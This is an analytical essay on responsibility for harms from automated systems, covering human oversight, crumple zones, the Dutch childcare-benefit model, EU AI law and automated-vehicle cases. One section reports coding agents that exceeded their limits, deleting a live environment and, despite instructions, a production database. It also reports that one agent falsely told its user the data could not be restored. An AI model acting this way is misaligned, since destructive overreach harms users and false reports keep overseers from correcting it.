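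Tracing has a different weakness, because the wrong person can satisfy it too easily. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of the automated system was not a factor in the crash. She understood her duty to watch the road, so one could trace the car's behaviour to her and stop there. One set of proposals for autonomous weapons, which Calvert summarises, gives the human the roles of preventing failures, exercising moral judgement and acting as an "accountability attractor". A human who has only the last of these roles can fairly be described as a crumple zone.

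To avoid this, the condition has to require identifying everyone who had substantial control, rather than at least one person. Calvert describes a similar attempt for automated driving, in which researchers identify the people involved and score how far each can exercise meaningful control. He also criticises a framework for weapons that covers only the operator. Such scores depend on someone's judgement of what each person could do, but the method would at least include Uber's managers.

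Tracing can also be too hard to satisfy. If "understands" means being able to explain why the system produced a particular output, nobody may understand a large AI model well enough. If it means knowing roughly how often the system fails and in what circumstances, a well-informed official could qualify. This weaker understanding seems enough for deciding whether to deploy a system, but not for answering the claimant who asks why her score was 87.

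The word "meaningful" adds to the confusion. According to Miller, it can mean that the control is effective, or that people use it in a morally correct way. The manager who hid the letter had very effective control over the refusals. If her control wasn't meaningful, that is because she used it badly. Someone can therefore lack meaningful human control and still be fully responsible. Those who want to prevent responsibility gaps should insist on effective control and judge separately how people use it.

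Other proposals are easier for engineers to apply, because they limit what the system may do. Calvert lists three from the weapons debate: confining the system to certain conditions, requiring a person to control all critical events, and having people supervise it constantly. Uber combined the first and last. It allowed its car to drive itself only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or snow, with a person watching. These restrictions kept the car out of some difficult situations, but pedestrians could still cross the routes anywhere, and its software could not handle that.

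### What AI agents add

AI agents make both conditions harder to meet, because they carry out many steps on their own and can finish before anyone looks. Medsker and Virmani describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in a tool that shows customers their cloud-computing costs. The agent deleted the whole live environment and began to rebuild it, which led to a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. The company required two people to approve changes by human engineers but had not extended this rule to agents.

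They conclude that the engineer became a crumple zone for a failure that no human could have prevented. The second half goes too far, because somebody could have given the agent narrower permissions or applied the approval rule to it, even though nobody could have stopped it once it had started. Whether the engineer was a crumple zone depends on who set those permissions. If he had chosen them against the company's advice, "user error" would be partly right. If they were the normal permissions for his job, the fault lies with whoever let agents inherit them.

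The same correction applies to their main thesis. They describe an "accountability vacuum" in which a failure is "everyone's and no one's", and attribute it to spread-out causes, the speed of agents and missing legal rules. But they also assign clear duties to developers and deployers, so their view is closer to the problem of many hands than to Matthias's gap. People made the relevant choices, and describing the agent as autonomous draws attention away from them.

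Another of their examples shows why tracing requires records. In 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, which deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives although he had told it not to touch live data. When he asked whether he could restore the data, the agent said no, but he then recovered it himself. The agent's account would have misled an investigator who relied on it, so Medsker and Virmani want logs made at the time that record each action and the data it used, rather than explanations produced afterwards.

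Lemkin's instruction was also only text, which the agent could fail to follow. Withdrawing its permission to change live data would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent did. Restricting permissions in this way is a practical way to keep an agent's ability from exceeding its authority where a mistake would do serious damage.

Medsker and Virmani say the person who has to approve an agent's actions needs three things: information about why the agent proposes an action and whether it is reversible, enough time to consider this information, and a refusal that the system will actually enforce. Without these, they argue, a review step mainly shields the company from liability. They support this with examples rather than data. Some companies surely add a review step because they hope it will work, but the effect on the reviewer may be the same.

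Suppose the benefit office replaces its scoring software with an agent that collects the papers, decides the claims and sends the letters. One night it sends 400 wrong refusals. The caseworker on duty had pressed "approve batch" on a screen that showed only the number of letters. Blaming him would be unfair, but someone could have predicted the agent's behaviour. Somebody decided that the agent could send letters in batches of 400, and somebody designed a screen that didn't show their contents. If the office kept no record of who made these decisions, it should answer for that too.

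## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers, operators and users

Even a complete record of how the agent came to send 400 wrong refusals wouldn't show how much responsibility each person involved should bear. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules for dividing it, and these rules often lead to different results in the same case.

### Five rules

By custom, makers are responsible for a product working correctly, and users are responsible for using it correctly. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a man who hits somebody with a hammer is responsible for the injury, but the manufacturer is responsible if the head comes loose from the handle. Responsibility is divided this way because each side can check its own part. The division works well in the benefit office when a clerk types in the wrong date of birth, or when the software adds up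 a claimant's income incorrectly.

The split works badly when the maker also decides what counts as correct use. In one of their scenarios, a manufacturer advertises that its car can complete a whole trip by itself, but the owner has to stay alert in case she needs to take over. If she looks away and the car crashes, the manufacturer can say that she misused it, although few people could stay alert for hours. The split also fails for software that learns from its users. Even if the developer delivered a sound product and the caseworkers followed the guidance, the software can still learn to refuse people unfairly.

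Another rule assigns more responsibility to whoever exerts more control. This is fair because people should answer for what they can influence. The rule rightly reduces the responsibility of an operator who loses the connection to a remotely controlled ship just before a collision. But the manager who hid the developer's letter exerted no control over the honest claim, so she would carry no responsibility for its refusal. An office could also reduce its responsibility by handing more decisions to the software. To avoid these results, the rule has to count the control people could have exerted as well as the control they did exert.

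Dividing responsibility by knowledge handles the manager's case better, since somebody who knows about a danger may be able to prevent it. However, a developer that never tests its model for unfairness would carry less responsibility than one that does, because it would know less. The usual correction is to also hold people responsible for what they should have known, but then somebody has to decide how much testing a developer should do. Knowledge also doesn't make people responsible for decisions they have no authority over. A caseworker who has worked out that house moves inflate the score, and has told his manager, can't be blamed for the scores his colleagues keep accepting.

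In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi focused less on blame than on cost. He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, which is a reason to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. Suppose the developer can correct the weight its model gives to house moves for €30,000. If it doesn't, fifty benefit offices each spend €4,000 a year checking address histories, €200,000 in total. Making the developer pay for wrong refusals gives it a reason to correct the model, which lowers the total cost.

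But the person who could most easily prevent a harm may be its victim. The honest claimant could have taken ten minutes to write and enclose a note explaining why she had moved so often, yet it would be absurd to make her bear the loss of her flat for that reason. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later asked which party is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison. The claimant isn't, because she doesn't know that the software counts her moves. But if the form asked her to explain any recent moves and she overlooked the question, even this test might assign the loss to her. Calabresi accepted that justice limits the pursuit of lower costs.

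The last rule makes whoever profits from an activity pay for the harm it causes. In the 1890s, the French jurist Louis Josserand and others used this idea to argue that factory owners should compensate injured workers even when the owners were not at fault. The rule suits the careful benefit office that cuts its wrong refusals to 20 a year. The office saves money by using the software, so it seems fair that it should compensate those 20 applicants, although nobody did anything wrong. The rule works much less well when a volunteer publishes a carelessly built model for free. He earns nothing from it, so he would pay nothing, while a hospital that took every precaution in using it would pay for his mistakes.

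These rules conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different senses of responsibility. Control and knowledge are the ordinary conditions for blame. Prevention cost and profit are reasons to make somebody pay compensation, and the customary split mostly assigns duties in advance. A developer could therefore owe compensation for a harm even if only the manager deserves blame for it.

### Who is responsible, in what sense and for what

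Porter and colleagues offer a way to distinguish such answers. For the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", they ask separately who A is, in which of the four senses A is responsible, and what O is.

The third part, the occurrence, is easy to neglect. It can be a decision, action or omission by a person or institution, the equivalent output of an AI system (marked with a star to distinguish it), or a consequence such as an injury. "Who is responsible for the safety of the system?" is too general to have a useful answer, because a radiologist, for example, may be responsible for acting on a system's diagnosis but not for the threshold at which the system classifies a scan as high-risk.

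Their main example is an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering an uncrewed cargo ship. She sees that it will hit another vessel, but the connection drops before she can change course. The ship switches to steering itself, but its cameras are covered in salt, so it doesn't detect the other vessel. Several of that vessel's crew die in the collision.

Porter and colleagues trace the deaths back to the omissions that contributed to them, and then to the actors behind each omission. The operator had a legal duty to avoid collisions, and her failure to send a command was one of the causes. But she didn't fail voluntarily, so she does not seem to be morally responsible, unless she could have raised the alarm in some other way. The shipowner may be liable for not having the cameras cleaned, the camera's manufacturer for not designing it for salt water, and the communications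 provider for the lost connection. The ship's software was also a cause, but it has no moral or legal responsibility.

These findings can all be true at once, so the parties don't have to dispute a single verdict. The analysis also divides moral responsibility into answerability and blame. A person is answerable for what she has done voluntarily and with some idea of the consequences, which means others may ask her for her reasons. She deserves blame only if she also failed in a duty. The official who chose 80 as the threshold in the benefit office has to explain that choice even if she made it carefully.

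The framework doesn't determine how much each party owes, and Porter and colleagues present it as preparation for debating that question, not as a solution. It also can't identify a party's duties if nobody has defined them. In the ship example, much depends on whether cleaning the lenses was the job of the owner, a contractor or nobody.

### Green's case against relying on the operator

Governments have often given operators the duty of preventing harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

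Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people can tell when to use it. London police officers testing live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants despite risk scores that favored release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Under the "meaningful" policies, overseers must understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing a risk score leads people to give more weight to risk, often without noticing.

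Requiring human oversight that doesn't work may do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe and by moving responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but called it merely a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

Green's clearest example of the shift is from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief said facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers.

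The 96% figure also affects how responsibility is divided between the detective and the chief. If the detective knew how rarely the system was right, he had an especially good reason to look for other evidence, and he had the authority and presumably the skill to do so. If nobody had told him, more of the responsibility falls on the chief. Green allows for this in a footnote, where he says that operators should not be immune, but their accountability should depend on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to do the job.

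His evidence for the first flaw is better than his evidence for the second. Many experiments support the claim that people oversee algorithms badly, although he acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He supports the claim that oversight policies shift blame with a few examples. Agencies and vendors used the operator as an excuse in these cases, but the examples don't show that they would have accepted more responsibility without such a policy.

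### Making the institution justify the system first

Green proposes making the agency, rather than the operator, responsible for showing that a high-stakes system is acceptable. Before using the system, the agency would have to answer two questions in a published report.

One question is whether the algorithm belongs in this decision at all. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be banned however accurate they become. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make decisions that need little judgement, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

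The other question is whether people can oversee the system. Green wants this tested first on laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then on the staff who will do the job, with monitoring once the system is in use. An elected body or the public would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which requires city departments to get the council's permission.

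An obvious objection is that testing takes staff time, and the amount depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Suppose the benefit office wants to know what share of wrong refusals its caseworkers catch, to within about 10 percentage points. It needs roughly 96 wrong refusals to test this. If 10% of refusals are wrong, caseworkers have to review 960 files, which takes 24 hours at ninety seconds each. An expert needs another 160 hours, at ten minutes per file, to find the right answers. The total is about five weeks' work for one person, which even a small office could probably manage. If only 1% are wrong, the same test takes about a year of work. The office could save time by planting known errors among the files, but caseworkers may look harder for errors when they see more of them than usual. Offices could share the cost of a test, though Green notes that the way staff respond to an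 algorithm depends on local details, so one office's results may not apply to another.

Delay also harms people if the new system is better than the old procedure. Imagine that caseworkers without software wrongly refuse 300 claimants a year. Good software would reduce this to 100, so waiting six months for approval would mean 100 more wrong refusals. Bad software would increase it to 500, which would mean 400 more wrong refusals if nobody noticed for two years. On these numbers, and assuming the test can tell good software from bad, the delay is worthwhile if the software has more than a 20% chance of being bad. An agency buying a well-tested product for routine work might reasonably put the chance lower. Green restricts his procedure to high-stakes uses, which helps, and an agency can shorten the delay by running the software alongside its ordinary decisions without acting on the results.

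A more basic objection is that tests measure averages, while human judgement is needed partly for cases that nobody anticipated, such as a claimant who has just left a women's refuge. Green thinks decisions that need such judgement should stay with people, so he doesn't want to add a human overseer to make up for a rigid algorithm.

But this leaves unassisted staff with a much lighter burden of proof. People decide by default in three of his four combinations of judgement and trustworthiness, and the agency doesn't have to show that they decide well. The judges he cites used their discretion in biased ways, so it would be more consistent to test the existing procedure too.

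He is also too pessimistic about letting people request human review of an automated decision. He is right that this puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom won't know how to use it. He expects reviewers to make decisions worse, but his evidence mostly concerns people judging an algorithm's output from the information in front of them. A claimant who appeals can add new information, such as the reason she moved.

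### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In the Netherlands, a risk model with human review operated for years before an outside body examined it. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the official account, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020. It concerns Toeslagen, the part of the tax administration that pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. Toeslagen pays parents in advance, checks some applications, and recovers any money it decides they shouldn't have received.

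From 2013, Toeslagen used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Its staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Every month, caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications, but they couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. Parents whose applications were selected could have their payments delayed and be asked for documents.

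One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the director of Toeslagen, not having it increased the risk score but was never enough for a high score by itself. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, which the model didn't check. The authority found that using nationality in this way was discriminatory, and unnecessary because a less intrusive method was available. Toeslagen removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

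A person reviewed every application the model selected, which met a simple requirement for human review. But that review could hardly have revealed the discrimination. A caseworker could treat each file fairly and still not notice that foreign parents were selected more often than they should have been. Caseworkers would have had to compare the selected applications with all the others to see this, and that was not part of their job.

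The table shows what each party could do and know. The last column is a judgement based on the matching principle, not a finding of the authority.

| Party | Ability | Authority | Knowledge | Responsibility it should have carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who trained the model (developer) | Could test and remove indicators | Trained the model; who approved the indicators is unclear | Could see that nationality affected the score | Justifying each indicator and reporting unfair effects |
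| Managers of Toeslagen (deployer) | Could order tests, keep records and tell caseworkers the reasons for selection | Decided how to use the model | Knew or should have known what it used | Most of the blame for the discriminatory selection |
| Caseworkers (operators) | Could check a file, but not how the model had selected it | Could approve or correct an application or ask for documents | Did not know why the model had selected a file | Checking each file carefully and fairly |
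| Minister of Finance | Could act only through officials | Had final authority over the tax administration | Depended on what officials reported | Legal responsibility, and answering to parliament |
| Parents | Could supply documents | None over the selection | Could not learn the reason from the caseworker | Giving correct information |

The parents were the first to bear the consequences, although they had no responsibility for the selection. Toeslagen wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters, and some had to repay thousands of euros. A high risk score did not by itself lead to this. Separate investigations of organised fraud, in which Toeslagen also used nationality, and harsh rules on recovering money contributed too.

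The state faced consequences later. In December 2020, the government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and in January 2021 it resigned over the wider affair. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a junior finance minister, accepted the authority's conclusions and reported that the authority had decided on a fine in November 2021. The fine was €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Nextens. One part of the state paid it to another, so taxpayers, including the parents, bore the cost.

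This outcome only partly fits Green's theory. As he would expect, the review of each file did nothing to stop the discrimination. But the consequences fell on the parents and then on the political leadership, not on the caseworkers, and they largely missed the people in between, who had chosen the indicators and decided how to use the model.

The choice of rule would have made little difference. The managers and the staff who trained the model had the most control and could have known the most. Removing the indicator was also far cheaper than correcting its effects, and the state saved money by finding incorrect applications. Only the customary split would have given a poor answer, because the caseworkers used the model as intended and its makers worked for the organisation that used it. The Dutch failure therefore came less from choosing the wrong rule than from nobody effectively having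 the job of checking the selection for discrimination.

Green's procedure might have caught the problem earlier, since a public list of indicators that included nationality would probably have caused protest. Agencies often object that publishing indicators helps fraudsters avoid them. That objection is fair for an indicator such as distance to a childcare centre, but much weaker for nationality, which hardly anybody can change to avoid a check.

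### Roles, tests and records

A division of responsibility works only if people know their part before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues suggest that, to be assigned fairly, a role should be clear, fit the context, not conflict with the person's other duties, and not demand more than the person can do with the support available. They consider it unfeasible, for example, to expect somebody to take over an automated vehicle safely in less than ten seconds.

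"The caseworker ensures that scores are fair" fails at least two of these conditions, because it is vague and he can't do it in ninety seconds. A better version would say that he checks the address history of anyone who has moved twice in two years, has ten minutes to do it, may set the score aside without asking permission, and gets credit in his quota for the extra time. The developer's role could include reporting known errors to two named officials within a week, so that one manager could no longer keep the warning to herself. The owner of a partly automated car should have very few duties, such as installing updates and cleaning the cameras, because no employer trains her or gives her time for more.

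Written roles can also make scapegoating easier if the office records that the caseworker is responsible without checking that he can catch errors. Before assigning him the responsibility, the office must test him with the normal screen, the normal quota and files with known errors, and count how many he catches. If he misses most of them, it has to change the job or the software, or stop relying on him to prevent the harm. It should repeat the test after an update or a change in the quota. It must also test whoever is supposed to notice patterns across files, since a caseworker could pass his own test even in an office that discriminates.

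The fourth property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose is a connection between what the system did and what people decided. Records provide this connection and let an investigator trace a harm back to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should also be aware at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software will carry it out. The group wants organisations to log all relevant decisions about design, use and policy.

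The log has to cover earlier choices as well as button presses. For the 400 wrong refusals, a record of button presses alone would identify only the caseworker who approved the batch. For the threshold of 80, the log should also list the alternatives the official considered, the error rates she had seen, and the date on which somebody would review her choice. Nobody can record everything in such detail, so an office should concentrate on choices that affect who gets harmed, such as those about indicators, thresholds, quotas and permissions.

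People may write such records defensively, listing every risk they can think of so that nobody can accuse them of missing one. This tactic is less useful if a named reader has to respond to each warning, because a long list of trivial risks would soon annoy her. The developer and the office should also each keep a copy, so that neither can make an embarrassing record disappear on its own.

In the Dutch case, Toeslagen had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not verify the tax administration's statement that it had used the nationality indicator since 2013. In July 2017, the tax administration had told the authority that it didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of Toeslagen conceded that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete. A document of the Tweede Kamer, the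 lower house of parliament, quotes ministers as saying that they had no complete and accurate picture of the tax administration's many other ways of selecting people, such as database searches.

Toeslagen also couldn't give the authority a good reason for needing nationality at all. If somebody had been required to write down that reason under their own name in 2013, they might have noticed that they didn't have one.

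## How the law divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act includes a duty for the benefit office to give its caseworkers the authority to overrule the scoring software, but the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027, so it does not yet apply in December 2026. Other laws already apply, and they divide responsibility differently for refused benefits, car crashes and medical injuries.

### What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

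Most of the duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so the office's software would almost certainly count.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

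Together, the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs. The developer would have to explain that house moves inflate the score, and the office would have to pick caseworkers who understand this and let them act on it. This ties authority to ability, which is close to the second half of the matching principle.

Neither article mentions time, though. An office could train its caseworkers well, give them full authority to approve claims and still allow them only ninety seconds per file. A regulator might count enough time as part of the "necessary support", but the phrase is vague enough for a deployer to argue otherwise. Making caseworkers aware of automation bias also doesn't ensure that they will resist it.

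The Act doesn't settle whether the caseworker is to blame for a wrong refusal. Its fines are aimed at organisations and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. But each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a benefit office might face no fine, while its managers can still discipline the caseworker under employment law.

The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National lawmakers can exempt the police from this rule where they consider it disproportionate. In a case like the wrongful arrest in Detroit, a second person might have caught the false match, but only by looking for other evidence instead of comparing the same two photographs.

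Article 25, as adopted in 2024, gives a deployer the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the benefit office used a general-purpose chatbot to rank claims by risk of fraud, it would have to test and document the system as a developer does. The original developer would still have to help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

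The rule is fair where the deployer made the risky choice, but the office may lack the skills its new duties require. A small office can't test a language model as thoroughly as the firm that trained it. The rule works best as a deterrent, because an office that reads it in time will probably leave the chatbot alone. It also doesn't cover some important choices. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 would change how many honest people the software flags, but it probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification if the developer had planned for adjustable thresholds.

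### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, citing mainly delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. The law firm Cooley reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, so a public office that already uses its software could have longer.

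The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The legislators argued that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms. They may be right, but this was the only provision of the Act that already required the office to teach its caseworkers anything about the software.

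Another change should make oversight easier by allowing deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of where bias can arise. In the Dutch childcare-benefit case, nobody had the job of comparing the selected applications with the rest. The new rule would allow a deployer to make that kind of comparison but does not require it.

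The Omnibus also gives developers some influence over which duties apply to them. AI in a product can be high-risk if it has a safety function, and that depends on the purpose the developer assigns it. A system meant solely for convenience or user assistance does not qualify. The customary split between makers and users has the same weakness, because it also gives developers some influence over their duties.

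For now, the claimant has better protection under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based "solely" on automated processing. Green thought such rules were easy to satisfy by adding a person who approves everything. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract.

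By the same reasoning, having a caseworker who refuses nearly every claim above 80 would not exempt the office from Article 22. National law can permit automated decisions with suitable safeguards, so the office might be acting lawfully, but the caseworker's signature alone would not be a defence.

### Testing whether oversight works

Once the high-risk duties apply, somebody will have to check whether a deployer's oversight is effective. In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum (2025) describe two methods, both unsatisfactory. An inspector can use a checklist, which takes few resources but may lead her to approve oversight that doesn't work. She can instead measure how well the overseers perform, but this takes a lot of resources and depends on the local context.

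A checklist for the benefit office might cover whether caseworkers have been trained, whether the screen has an override button and whether the guidance permits its use. The office in the original example could meet all three requirements after an afternoon's course, but the honest claimant would still lose her flat, and only a test with known errors would reveal the problem.

Langer and colleagues also point out that the standards are hard to measure. The Act does not specify what share of errors an "effective" overseer should catch, and no single figure would suit both a benefit office and a hospital. A reasonable compromise would use checklists for most deployers and require measured tests where errors are serious and hard to reverse. Inspectors would then at least spend their limited time where wrongly judging oversight to be effective does the most damage.

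### Compensation in the European Union

None of these duties would compensate the claimant. A separate law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new one expressly covers it, including AI systems, and treats the developer as the manufacturer.

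The claimant would probably get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover economic losses, such as a lost benefit or a lost tenancy, or discrimination. She could claim only if the episode had caused her a medically recognised illness, including a mental one.

It would help much more if a diabetic ended up in hospital because a phone app recommended too much insulin after an update. A court would ask whether the app was as safe as people are entitled to expect, considering its instructions, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after the sale. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that the first version was safe, because it controlled the update. It would also be liable if it had failed to supply an update that the app needed to stay safe.

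The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption.

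This division of responsibility matches fairly closely who knows more about the system. The developer has the test results and the patient doesn't, so the developer bears more of the risk that nobody can explain what happened. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties makes the division somewhat less helpful to claimants, who cannot point to a breach before those duties take effect.

The directive also narrows Matthias's responsibility gap in liability, because a developer may have to pay for behaviour that it did not predict. But the developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. Victims will therefore still bear the loss from some unforeseeable harms.

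Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity are exempt. If a company builds a model that a volunteer made carelessly into a medical product, the company is liable for the resulting defect. That is a better result than the profit rule alone gave, because the company could have tested the model before selling the product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so if a state is late, a patient there has to sue under the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible. Products that came onto the market before the deadline stay under the old rules in every member state. Even in states that meet the deadline, the first judgments about AI are likely to take years.

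Claims against deployers depend mostly on national rules about fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. Under certain conditions, a court could have presumed that a deployer's breach of a relevant duty of care had influenced the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. A person who thinks a firm carelessly used an AI system that was not defective must therefore still prove carelessness and causation under national law, often without access to the firm's records.

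### Drivers of automated cars

Britain has gone furthest in relieving the operator of responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself in certain conditions. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. She remains responsible for things she can control, such as insurance and seat belts. A company, usually the manufacturer, must answer to the regulator for how the car drives.

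When the car needs her to take over, it must give her enough time, and it must be able to cope safely if she doesn't. This avoids the design that Inagaki and Sheridan criticised, in which the car gives up control after a few seconds whatever the driver does. She becomes responsible again only once she has had a fair chance to regain control.

The Act also makes it an offence to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. If a crash happens while an automated car is driving, a 2018 law makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever is at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the manufacturer and the software supplier argue over liability.

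Most of this is not yet in force. The government said in 2025 that it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a British driver cannot yet rely on the immunity in December 2026.

German law keeps more of the responsibility with the person. Since 2017, anyone who switches on a highly automated driving function has remained the legal driver, even while the car steers. She may take her attention off the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals her to, or when she ought to notice that she must. The second condition is hard to meet, since she may have stopped watching because the law lets her. The car's owner is also liable to victims even when not at fault, which protects victims but does little to settle who was to blame.

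In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk man who had switched on his car's driving assistance, fitted a device that made the car register hands on the wheel, and moved to the passenger seat. The courts convicted him of dangerous driving because the assistance did not replace him as the driver. This is an easy case under the matching principle, since he had deliberately disabled the check on his attention.

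China's rules for more automated cars are less uniform. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the driver responsible for violations if the car has one, and the owner or manager if it is fully driverless. Whoever pays the victim can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This helps the victim, but an owner who cannot examine the software may find it hard to prove a defect.

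### Benavides v. Tesla

The British immunity would not cover a driver using the 2019 version of Tesla's Autopilot, because it required her to watch the road all the time. American law also treats her as the driver. The question in *Benavides v. Tesla* was whether Tesla could be liable too.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and limited the speed to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, and a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it on the floor.

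The road ended at a junction. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, which did not help the driver, who was looking at the floor. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

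McGee admitted that he could have prevented the crash. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that stopping at signs was his job and that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. But he had expected the car to avoid a collision if he made a mistake. "In that case, I do feel like it failed me," he told the jury, Insurance Journal reports.

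The plaintiffs did not need to show that McGee was blameless, only that a defect in the car had contributed to the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the three features that they thought the car should have had:

- a restriction that kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention
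- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

On the first point, Tesla's own manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

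Tesla also knew how McGee drove. Over three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the final trip, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning from another lockout. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

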